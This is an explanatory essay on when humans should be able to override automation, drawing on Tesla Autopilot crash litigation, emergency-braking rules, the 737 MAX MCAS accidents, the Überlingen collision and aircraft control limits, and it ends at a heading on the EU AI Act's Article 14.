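The United States does not require intelligent speed assistance in new cars, so manufacturers can leave it out to avoid annoying customers. In a 2025 IIHS survey, more than 60% of US drivers said they would accept a system that gave audible and visual warnings when they exceeded the speed limit, and about half would accept one that slowed the car. Drivers who say they would accept a warning may still turn it off on the road.

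In June 2026, the IIHS published a draft test meant to promote systems that "balance effectiveness and consumer acceptance". Testers first switch the system off, restart the car and check whether the system is on again, repeating this three times. They then drive past two signs to see whether the car displays each limit and how it responds to the lower one. Finally, they pass a 25 mph sign and a 45 mph sign at 5–9, 10–14 and 15 mph or more above the limit, and record the car's response for 30 seconds.

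Some cars let the driver choose how far above the speed limit the warning starts. Under the draft, testers select the largest tolerance, restart the car, and test with whatever setting remains. A manufacturer therefore can't earn a good result with a strict factory setting if an owner can relax it permanently.

Starting warnings at 5 mph over the limit probably also reduces annoyance. European cars may allow a tolerance of at most 3% before they warn, which is less than 1 mph at 30 mph. In a 2024 telephone survey cited by the IIHS, half of American drivers admitted driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the previous month. A 5 mph tolerance would avoid warnings for small lapses and still warn drivers going 15 mph over, but it would not prevent a false warning when the car reads the limit as 20 mph too low.

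The IIHS's draft test does not measure how often a car gives false warnings. Testers use a closed track in daylight and dry weather, with standard signs and no parallel road, and these conditions are easy for a camera. The MG ZS might well read every sign on such a track. The IIHS will decide how to score the results after a first round of tests, so it could still add a drive on public roads and mark cars down for false warnings there.

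## Automatic braking and steering that the driver's pedal can cancel

A driver who presses the accelerator to override a speed limiter wants more speed, but in a car that also steers and brakes by itself, the same press may cancel other functions too, and the driver may not know which. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida overrode his cruise control with the accelerator, looked down for a phone he had dropped, and hit a parked car, killing a woman standing beside it. In 2025 a Miami jury had to decide how much of the blame belonged to Tesla.

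### What a press, a turn or a touch of the brake does

Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. A car that does both at once is usually at level 2 on the automation scale of SAE, an engineering standards body. At that level the driver must still watch the road and is responsible for the car. Automatic emergency braking works in the background and brakes when the sensors detect a likely collision, often after a warning.

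The details vary between manufacturers, but the usual responses are these.

| Function | What the driver does | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Presses the accelerator | The car exceeds the set speed and returns to it when the driver lets go |
| Adaptive cruise control | Presses the brake | Cruise control stops until the driver resumes it |
| Lane centring | Turns the wheel firmly | The steering assistance gives way, then resumes or stays off |
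| Emergency braking | Presses the accelerator hard or swerves | In many cars, the braking stops or does not begin |

Automatic braking and steering systems normally detect pedestrians with a machine-learning model trained on images, but they usually need only a fixed rule to decide when to give way to the driver. The rule is based on measurements such as how far the pedal has moved or how hard the driver is twisting the wheel, which don't show why the driver is acting. A driver who presses the accelerator firmly may have seen the obstacle and be about to pass it, may not have seen it, or may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake.

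Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2016 that when the driver is steering, the car's computer cannot predict whether the driver will turn out of the way, so it brakes only at the last moment. When Autosteer, Tesla's lane centring, is on, he said, the computer can predict the car's path and brake earlier. By that reasoning, a car that is steering itself towards an obstacle should be an easy case for automatic braking, even if the driver controls the speed.

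### Sixty-six seconds on Card Sound Road

The facts of the Florida crash come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which records what the two sides agreed on and what they disputed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction in Key Largo. He had turned on Autopilot, Tesla's name for cruise control and Autosteer together. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, so he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while the car continued to steer.

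When a driver overrode the cruise control for six seconds, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. McGee's car displayed it 66 seconds before the crash. A car at 62 mph covers more than a mile in that time. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no warning and never applied its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut off with a visual alert, without giving a cause. McGee drove through the junction into the side of the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him.

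McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. At 62 mph, that is about 11 seconds. The owner's manual gave the collision warning a range of up to 525 feet, or just under six seconds. When the final alert came, he had about 150 feet left. Assuming hard braking on a dry road (0.8 g), a car needs roughly 160 feet to stop from that speed, so he could not have stopped in time even if he had braked instantly. With a one-second reaction time, he would still have hit the Tahoe at almost 50 mph. An audible warning three or four seconds earlier might have prevented the crash.

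### How the jury divided the fault

Tesla blames the recklessness of the driver, McGee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in Tesla's support, argues that he "overrode every safety feature" and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the result. The first claim goes further than the facts the two sides agreed on. They agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the accelerator is pressed by 20%, that McGee had not pressed it further than that, and that some of Autopilot was still working as a result. They disputed whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the emergency braking.

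Benavides's family and Angulo argued that the car lacked a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla stated in the manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but let drivers turn it on elsewhere. According to the plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, at least two other manufacturers already restricted their systems in 2019.

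Their case also had weaknesses. Moore never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have activated. He conceded that McGee could have been distracted and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers have at the same junction. McGee said he had understood that stopping at signs was his job, but he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. A driver can believe both if he treats the car as a backup for occasional lapses.

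The jury had reason to look beyond one lapse, because the car's records showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention over three months. Each lockout lasted only for that drive, and he had found that he could clear it by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive. On average, he was using Autopilot again after two and a half minutes. A reset at each start restores a protection in speed assistance, but here it restored the assistance to a driver who had just misused it.

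Moore argued that a one-week suspension would have kept Autopilot off on the day of the crash or made McGee more careful. Tesla replied that a different penalty would have changed the timing of all the earlier lockouts, so nobody could know whether McGee would have been suspended that day. Judge Beth Bloom found Tesla's argument persuasive but left the question to the jury. She noted that Tesla had since introduced such a suspension.

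In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It assigned the other 67% to McGee. Fortune (2025) reported before the trial that the plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled. Tesla owed compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

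Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit with the support of three states' attorneys general. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general want the verdict reversed or, failing that, punitive damages capped at three times the compensatory award. The cap would reduce the total to about $170 million. In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that defects contributed to the crash and that Autopilot had misled McGee about the car's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the judgment (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

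### When the car cannot tell what the driver means

McGee overrode the speed limit on purpose, but nothing suggests that he also meant to give up collision braking. A driver who wants to go faster on an empty road has no reason to. It is therefore safest to treat a moderate press as a request to change only the speed, and to leave the emergency functions on until the driver responds to the obstacle, such as by steering around it.

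A driver's intent is harder to infer from a pedal pressed to the floor. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a street in Texas and killed a woman inside her house. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) reports that, according to a Tesla vice president, the driver had overridden the self-driving system by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%" and the car was doing 73 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that a fully pressed accelerator had overridden the system, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports. This finding does not establish whether the driver meant to accelerate, because a driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake would also be expected to press it fully.

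Extra evidence about the driver can help. Suppose the sensors have correctly detected an obstacle while the driver is pressing the accelerator, and nine in ten such drivers (an invented figure) have seen it and are dealing with it. If the car brakes for everyone, nine of every ten interventions are unnecessary. Braking every time is worthwhile only if failing to prevent a crash does more than nine times as much harm as an unnecessary stop.

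Now add a camera that finds 80% of distracted drivers looking away from the road, but only 5% of attentive ones. Among drivers who are looking away, the share who are distracted is

0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

Braking is then worthwhile even if a crash the system fails to prevent does only about 60% as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Such a crash usually does far more harm, so the case for braking is strong. In this example, the evidence about what the press means has changed while the pedal has stayed in the same position.

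The car also has milder options than braking. A loud warning would only briefly annoy an attentive driver, and it might have been enough in Key Largo. If the driver does not respond, the car could ignore the accelerator and begin to brake, then let a second, firm press cancel the braking. That would let a driver accelerate away from danger, for example off a railway crossing, but it would not stop a panicking driver who presses the wrong pedal twice. Japan plans to require new automatic cars to suppress sudden acceleration from a standstill when an obstacle is directly ahead, a situation in which few people would floor the accelerator deliberately.

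### Drivers who stop supervising

The problem extends beyond McGee and his 23 lockouts. *Evidence review exploring human factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Cretch, Spray and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK Department for Transport, covers 59 papers on level 2 systems, selected from 6,210 published since 2017. The 59 include simulator studies, on-road studies, surveys and earlier reviews. Drivers often overestimated what the systems could do and were unsure of their own responsibilities. They also paid less attention, and were less aware of their surroundings, than when driving manually.

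This was a rapid review of studies with very different methods, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Individual experiments show more clearly how the effect develops. In a 2021 field trial by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 20 volunteers drove one of two cars for about a month. By the end, drivers using lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Once used to it, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The exact multiples are uncertain with so few people, but a short test drive would have missed the change over the month.

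Drivers may also fail to intervene when they are watching the road. In 2018 Victor and colleagues, working with Volvo Cars, had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. Some had trusted the car to deal with it, which corresponds to the "strong" form of automation bias. Such trust is more reasonable on a test track than on a public road, because participants may assume that the experimenters would keep them safe.

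Design and marketing can add to the problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, concluded that Autopilot had a lot of control over the car but weak checks on its use, and that its name encouraged too much trust. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. In a large fleet, 7% is many drivers, even if the survey suggests that most people understood.

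Cretch and colleagues list training, clearer displays, and monitoring of the driver's eyes, head and hands among the proposed remedies. McGee's car monitored only the force on the steering wheel. According to the Chamber of Commerce, he was steering with one hand while he searched for the phone with the other, so a force sensor could plausibly have registered him as attentive.

### Earlier braking for a driver who looks away

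Euro NCAP now gives carmakers credit for combining the two kinds of evidence. Under its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a camera-based system can score up to 25 points for detecting and responding to distraction, phone use, drowsiness and similar states. The protocol defines a long distraction as a single look away from the road lasting three to four seconds. Repeated glances also count when they total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The protocol covers glances at a phone in the lap and at the passenger's footwell with the driver leaning over, which is close to what McGee did.

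To earn the points for intervention, the car must warn of a collision or brake at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. At 62 mph, a car covers about 18 feet in that time. If it brakes at 0.8 g, starting 18 feet sooner lets it stop just short of an obstacle it would otherwise hit at 20 mph. An earlier warning without earlier braking would help less, since the driver still has to look up and react.

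The protocol also lets lane assistance become less sensitive, or stay silent, while the driver is attentive. Fewer unwanted corrections should give drivers less reason to switch the system off, as many British owners do. If one threshold applies to every driver, changing it to reduce false interventions increases missed ones, and vice versa. Using information about the driver can reduce both.

Euro NCAP requires driver monitoring to be on at the start of every journey, and a single brief push of a button must not turn it off. Once drivers have acknowledged the first distraction warning, they may silence further ones for the rest of the journey. They cannot manually restore the normal braking sensitivity, which returns when the system detects that they are attentive again, usually at least two seconds later. If the camera wrongly classifies a driver as distracted, the driver therefore has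 no direct way to correct it.

That is probably acceptable when the mistake only makes the car brake a fifth of a second early. It would be harder to defend if the same classification locked the driver out of a function or stopped the car. The camera system is also allowed to stop working in some conditions, such as when the driver wears very dark sunglasses, as long as it informs the driver. Euro NCAP rates cars but does not approve them for sale, so a manufacturer can still choose to do without the points.

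### Rules on cancelling and disabling emergency braking

UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans in Europe and many other countries, requires that the driver be able to interrupt the warning and the braking. The driver can do this with any "positive action" that indicates awareness of the emergency, and the regulation's examples are pressing the accelerator to the floor and using the indicator. The Texas crash suggests that a floored accelerator is weaker evidence of awareness than the regulation implies. If a manufacturer lets the driver switch off emergency braking, doing so must take at least two deliberate actions, and the function must come back on the next time the car starts.

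The US standard, FMVSS 127, is stricter about letting drivers switch off emergency braking. The rule, which NHTSA issued in 2024, prohibits controls whose only purpose is to disable the system, except in police vehicles. Other settings, such as a towing mode, may disable it as a side effect. The standard covers overrides less thoroughly. In its tests, the driver releases the accelerator after the collision warning, so a car can pass without being tested for how it responds when the driver keeps pressing the pedal.

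According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the standard requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and apply the brakes at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent. But the 62 mph requirement applies to a vehicle in the same lane and facing the same way. McGee hit the side of a car parked beyond the end of the road, so a car that met this requirement might still not have braked.

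Most manufacturers must comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking requirements by September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The present dates stand until the agency issues a final rule (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*). In NHTSA's early tests, cars from the 2025 model year did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency called the technology "mature enough to require" in 2024 and that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary.

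### The danger of braking for nothing

Carmakers object that a stricter standard will make cars brake when they should not. John Bozzella, head of the industry group suing to block the rule, says the rule will make driving "unpredictable and erratic" without substantial changes, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The Chamber of Commerce makes a related argument about Key Largo. It says that if Tesla's cars had braked for hazards outside their lane, they would also have braked more often for hazards that did not exist, and the driver behind might not have stopped in time.

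Automatic braking sometimes engages when there is no hazard. NHTSA has been investigating Freightliner trucks since May 2023 after 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle on the road, and some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Truckers blamed overpass shadows and guardrails on bends for similar events. In 2022 the agency opened an investigation into Teslas after 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking with driver assistance in use, from a fleet of about 416,000, or about one complaint for every 1,200 cars. Complaints can't show how often false braking happens, because most drivers who experience it probably never report it, and some who do may have missed a real hazard.

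The evidence on benefits is stronger. An IIHS analysis of police-reported crashes in 2017 found that cars with collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as the same models without them. NHTSA expects its standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. That forecast applies to systems that meet the full requirements, and the agency now doubts that cars can meet them on time.

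FMVSS 127 also tests for false braking. A car must drive over a steel plate in the road, and between two parked cars, without braking noticeably. The tests cover only these two situations, and neither includes a shadow or a bend, but they do prevent a manufacturer from passing by making the system brake at everything.

The objection is weakest against warnings. Moore complained that the car should have either warned McGee or braked, and a false beep does not cause a rear-end collision. Too many beeps would lead drivers to ignore them, but a car could reserve the loudest for when the driver is looking away and pressing the accelerator with an obstacle ahead, so an attentive driver would seldom hear it.

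## Aircraft automation that pilots must overrule or obey

Drivers seldom practise cancelling automatic braking, whereas airline pilots rehearse failures in simulators and have written procedures for disabling faulty automation. Yet in 2018 and 2019, two crews could not stop a faulty system from forcing their Boeing 737 MAX aircraft into a dive, and 346 people died. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew flew against a correct order from an automated system, and 71 people died. Both systems followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

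### One sensor and a moving tail

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. On the 737 MAX, a small vane on each side of the nose measures this angle, called the angle of attack. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that lowered the nose when the angle became too high. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the aircraft needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules on handling near a stall. But the aircraft remains stable and can land safely without MCAS.

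MCAS worked by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose by moving the control column, which moves hinged surfaces called elevators at the back of the stabiliser. To avoid holding the column for long periods, they "trim" the aircraft, using thumb switches on the control wheel to run an electric motor that tilts the whole stabiliser. If the stabiliser tilts far enough the wrong way, the elevators can't compensate.

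The original MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack vane. Each time, it moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of the stabiliser's current position. FAA (2020) explains that when the vane kept giving a falsely high reading, the pilot could trim the nose back up with a thumb switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

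The pilots could therefore override MCAS with the thumb switches, but to switch it off they had to use a pair of cutout switches between their seats. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) explains that moving either one to "cutout" disconnects the motor from both the automation and the pilots' thumb switches. The pilots can then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

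If the nose dropped, most pilots would first pull the column back. This normally stops the motor from trimming the nose down, but it did not stop MCAS.

### Five minutes over Ethiopia

The first of the two aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610, crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of its angle-of-attack vanes, and nobody detected the error when mechanics installed the vane. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. Ethiopian Airlines had added the procedure to its manual before Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board.

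The table's timings come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), and some of the stabiliser positions come from the preliminary report. On the stabiliser's scale, 0 is fully nose-down and 4 is neutral.

| Minutes and seconds after the vane failed | Event | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The left vane's reading jumps, reaching 74.5°, while the right one peaks at 15.3° | 5.6 |
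| 1:16 | MCAS acts for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 1:30 | The captain trims nose-up for about two seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:38 | MCAS acts again | 0.4 |
| 1:44 | The captain trims nose-up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:54 | The crew moves the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 1:59 | MCAS commands a third movement, but the motor is disconnected | 2.3 |
| 3:05 | The first officer tries the hand wheel without success | 2.1–2.3 |
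| 4:27 | With the motor reconnected, the crew trims nose-up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
| 4:37 | MCAS acts for about five seconds | 1.0 |
| 5:00 | The recording ends with the nose more than 40° down | About 1 |

Well before MCAS acted, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made his display show too low a speed and altitude. Two attempts to engage the autopilot failed, and then it worked for 32 seconds. During that time the captain called for the flaps to come up, as pilots normally do after take-off. Once the autopilot had disconnected itself and the flaps had finished retracting, MCAS could activate.

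The pilots resisted the automation, unlike most of those who had the automated checklist in the engine-fire simulation. By the end of the first MCAS activation, the captain was pulling on the column with about 90 pounds of force. The first officer, who had only 361 flight hours, suggested the cutout switches 35 seconds after that activation began.

The crew used the cutout switches while the stabiliser was still too far nose-down. It was at 2.3 units, compared with 4.6 before MCAS first acted. The captain's nine seconds of trimming had moved it 1.9 units, so at the same rate it would have needed about 11 more seconds to return to 4.6. Disconnecting the motor stopped MCAS from adding more nose-down trim, but it left about half of the existing nose-down trim in place and took away the easiest way to remove it. A crew would have done better to trim fully and then use the switches within five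 seconds, before MCAS could act again. That would have been hard to work out while the column was shaking and a voice was warning them not to sink.

For the next two and a half minutes, the crew pulled with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg). The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported after a few seconds that it was not working.

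The wheel was probably intact but too heavily loaded to turn. Air pressing on the stabiliser and elevators resists the wheel, and pulling the column back to hold the nose up adds to the resistance. Relaxing the pull would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the nose would have dropped. *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes simulator tests from the investigators' interim report. With the stabiliser about 2.5 units out of trim, a pilot could barely move the wheel at 220 knots and could not complete one turn. Flight 302 was flying at about 340 knots when the first officer tried. Aerodynamic loads rise roughly with the square of speed, so with the same surfaces at the same angles, the load would have been about 2.4 times as great.

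Finally the captain said they could not raise the nose enough and told the first officer to "put them up". A click on the recording sounds like the cutout switches returning to normal. The pilots could then have used electric trim to correct the trim error, but the recorder shows only two very short inputs. The investigators' timeline does not explain why they were so short. MCAS acted ten seconds later, and the crew could not pull out of the dive.

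Investigators disagree about how much of this to attribute to the crew. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian report names only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, and the American and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. NTSB (2023) objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. The recorder data give that objection some support, because the engines stayed near take-off power while the aircraft exceeded its 340-knot speed limit, which made the wheel harder to turn. But a stick shaker warns that the aircraft may be about to stall, so a crew who believed the warning had a reason to keep the power on.

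Boeing had relied on crews to handle MCAS malfunctions. Kahn and colleagues cite an NTSB review of the two fatal flights and a third that narrowly avoided a crash, which found that the pilots responded differently on each flight and that none of their responses matched what Boeing had assumed when it rated the danger. EASA adds that the crews had not received adequate training on MCAS and that multiple alerts made it harder for them to find the cause. On Flight 302, the pilots first named the left vane more than four minutes after it failed.

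This crew detected and identified the fault well. Disconnecting the motor was supposed to be enough, but the correction also took more strength than they had.

### What Boeing changed

FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to return in November 2020. These were the main changes to MCAS.

| Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|
| Used one vane | Compares both vanes and does not act on a faulty reading |
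| Could act again five seconds after each correction by the pilot | Acts once, and not again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount each time, however far it had already moved | Stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column |

According to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, the new software ignores the vanes if they disagree by more than 5.5°. On Flight 302 they disagreed by up to 59°, so the revised MCAS would not have acted.

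With only two vanes, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one. The design therefore gives up some protection against real stalls to avoid false activations, which is worthwhile because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. If, hypothetically, each vane read falsely high on one flight in 100,000, a system with one vane would act wrongly that often. If the vanes failed independently, both would read falsely high on only one flight in 10 billion. The real benefit is smaller because one repair shop could miscalibrate both vanes in the same way. The FAA therefore required airlines to test both vanes on every aircraft before it flew again.

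Boeing also had to fix the alert that warns pilots when the vanes' readings differ, which was supposed to be standard but worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. A new monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down wrong stabiliser commands from either. The FAA's principle was that safe flight after a stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. Under the override test, Boeing could no longer justify a system whose errors could do great harm by assuming that pilots would nearly always catch them in time.

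Pilots also gained a new override. EASA found in simulator tests that the procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much work, and the revised procedure lets them silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. EASA judged the maximum force needed to turn the hand wheel acceptable, but only in combination with the new software, procedures and training.

### Two crews and one collision

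The automation was right in the Überlingen accident. It was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether their paths are likely to cross. TCAS first warns both crews of traffic. If the danger grows, it issues each crew an instruction, such as "climb" or "descend". TCAS is advisory because it does not move the controls, but pilots are now supposed to treat its instructions as binding.

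On the night of 1 July 2002, a cargo Boeing 757 and a passenger Tupolev Tu-154, both controlled from a centre in Zurich, were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), found that the centre's managers had for years tolerated a practice in which one controller worked through quiet periods at night while the other rested. By the time the centre noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend, the required separation from the Boeing was no longer possible.

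Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned the Boeing's crew of traffic, and 14 seconds later it ordered them to descend. They switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and obeyed. TCAS ordered the Tupolev's crew to climb, but they kept descending. According to the cockpit recording, one of them pointed out that the system said "climb", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down.

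The Boeing's crew then received a TCAS instruction to descend faster and followed it. They reported their "TCAS descent" to Zurich 13 seconds before the collision, so for most of the descent the controller had no report that the Boeing was also descending. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

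### Why half-followed advice can be worse than none

The controller's instruction for the Tupolev to descend might well have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. But *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* notes that TCAS had coordinated its orders to the two aircraft, so each order was safe only if the other crew did not do the same thing.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and the collision-avoidance system TCAS orders one to climb and the other to descend, each at 1,500 feet per minute. If both crews obey, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart vertically after 30 seconds. If one crew ignores its order and stays level, they are 750 feet apart. If one crew does the opposite of its order, both aircraft climb or both descend, and they remain at the same height. A pilot who cannot climb when ordered to should therefore at least avoid descending.

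Even a small share of pilots who contradict TCAS can do a lot of harm. If each crew obeys with probability q and otherwise does the opposite, the chance that both aircraft go the same way is

2q(1 − q)

This is 18% if nine crews in ten obey and about 2% if 99 in 100 do. The formula assumes that the two crews decide independently, and real pilots who disobey may do something less harmful than the exact opposite.

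The usual test for an override does not work here because the right choice for one crew depends on what the other crew does. A pilot can have a good reason to follow the controller and still cause a collision if the other pilot follows TCAS. Both crews need to follow the same source, even if that source is sometimes wrong.

In 2002 the rules did not settle which source pilots should follow. BFU found the international, national and manufacturers' instructions on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguous rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, had led countries and manufacturers to interpret them differently. So two properly trained crews could respond to the same conflict in incompatible ways.

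Code7700, a website about flying, says that pilots trained in the United States already followed TCAS rather than the controller when the two conflicted, and that ICAO now agrees. This priority makes sense because TCAS takes the other aircraft's altitude from that aircraft's signals and can coordinate its orders to both crews within seconds, while a controller has to notice the conflict and then speak to each crew in turn. A controller may understand the wider traffic better, but that helps little when two aircraft are less than a minute from colliding.

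On Flight 302 the pilots had evidence that MCAS lacked, such as the right-hand instruments and the view outside. Over Überlingen both crews appear to have seen the other aircraft, but TCAS had information they could not reliably get by looking outside. The height and direction of lights are hard to judge at night, and neither crew could see what the other was about to do.

### Hard limits and soft limits

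Aircraft makers disagree about whether automation should limit what a pilot can do. Kahn and colleagues compare Airbus's "hard" limits with Boeing's "soft" ones. An Airbus normally blocks a command that would damage the structure or cause a loss of control. A Boeing warns the pilot or resists the command, but the pilot can still exceed the limit.

A hard limit helps most in an emergency that leaves no time for careful flying. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the aircraft will climb as steeply as it can without stalling. In an aircraft with soft limits, the pilot has to find the steepest safe climb by feel. Hard limits also protect against panicked inputs.

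The argument for soft limits, which pilots can exceed by pushing through resistance, is that designers can't foresee every emergency. A pilot about to hit the ground may reasonably prefer to risk bending the wings. The resistance also stops many accidental inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots reach a limit by mistake 99 times for every time they need to exceed it. Without resistance, letting pilots exceed the limit would be worthwhile only if blocking one necessary command did more than 99 times as much harm as allowing one mistake. If resistance stops 95 of the 99 mistakes but none of the necessary commands, that threshold falls to four times.

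A hard limit also depends on its sensors. If a false reading indicates that the aircraft is about to stall, a pilot who cannot override the limit may be unable to stop the nose from dropping. An aircraft can turn off its protections when its sensors disagree, but then the pilot has to take over at a difficult moment.

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, even though a stall warning was sounding. Kahn and colleagues report that a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to understand the situation. They also describe a concern that Airbus's approach had made pilots too dependent on automation and eroded their skills. Pilots get little practice at dealing with stalls if the aircraft nearly always prevents them.

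MCAS fits neither Boeing's nor Airbus's design philosophy well. Boeing's stated philosophy gives pilots final authority, but on Flight 302 that authority depended on thumb switches that reset MCAS and a wheel the pilots could not turn. Under Airbus's principles, automation must not lead the aircraft out of safe flight, but MCAS did. Kahn and colleagues argue that Boeing may also have broken its own rule of designing for pilots' past training, because it did not explain MCAS well to pilots.

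The safety record doesn't show which approach is better. Kahn and colleagues note that both makers' aircraft are very safe overall and conclude that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it clearly. Comparing whole fleets could not isolate the effect of the limits, because the aircraft differ in many other ways.

### A system that lands the aircraft itself

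Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger or pilot can start it by pressing a guarded button, and it can also start by itself if the pilot appears unresponsive. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency over the radio in a synthetic voice, lands, and stops on the runway. A pilot can cancel it by pressing the button that normally disconnects the autopilot.

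Autoland takes action itself, but the pilot can veto it with a control already used on ordinary flights. The pilot does not have to do anything else to prove fitness to fly. This suits a healthy pilot whose passenger has pressed the button by accident, but it is less suitable for one who is confused from lack of oxygen and wrongly feels well.

Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was in December 2025, on a twin-engine King Air that landed near Denver, Colorado. According to press reports based on the operator's account, the cabin lost pressure and the system engaged automatically. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, but reportedly chose to monitor Autoland rather than override it because of bad weather and mountainous terrain. The system reportedly still broadcast a radio message announcing "pilot incapacitation", so controllers who relied on it would have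 believed that nobody on board could fly the plane.

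## What product law requires of an override

Product law puts most of the duties on manufacturers because owners of ovens or insulin pumps do not get the kind of training that airlines can give pilots on when to overrule a machine. The most explicit rule on overrides is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. For AI built into products, the rule takes effect only in August 2028, and it leaves out many of the devices that people overrule at home.

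### What Article 14 asks for

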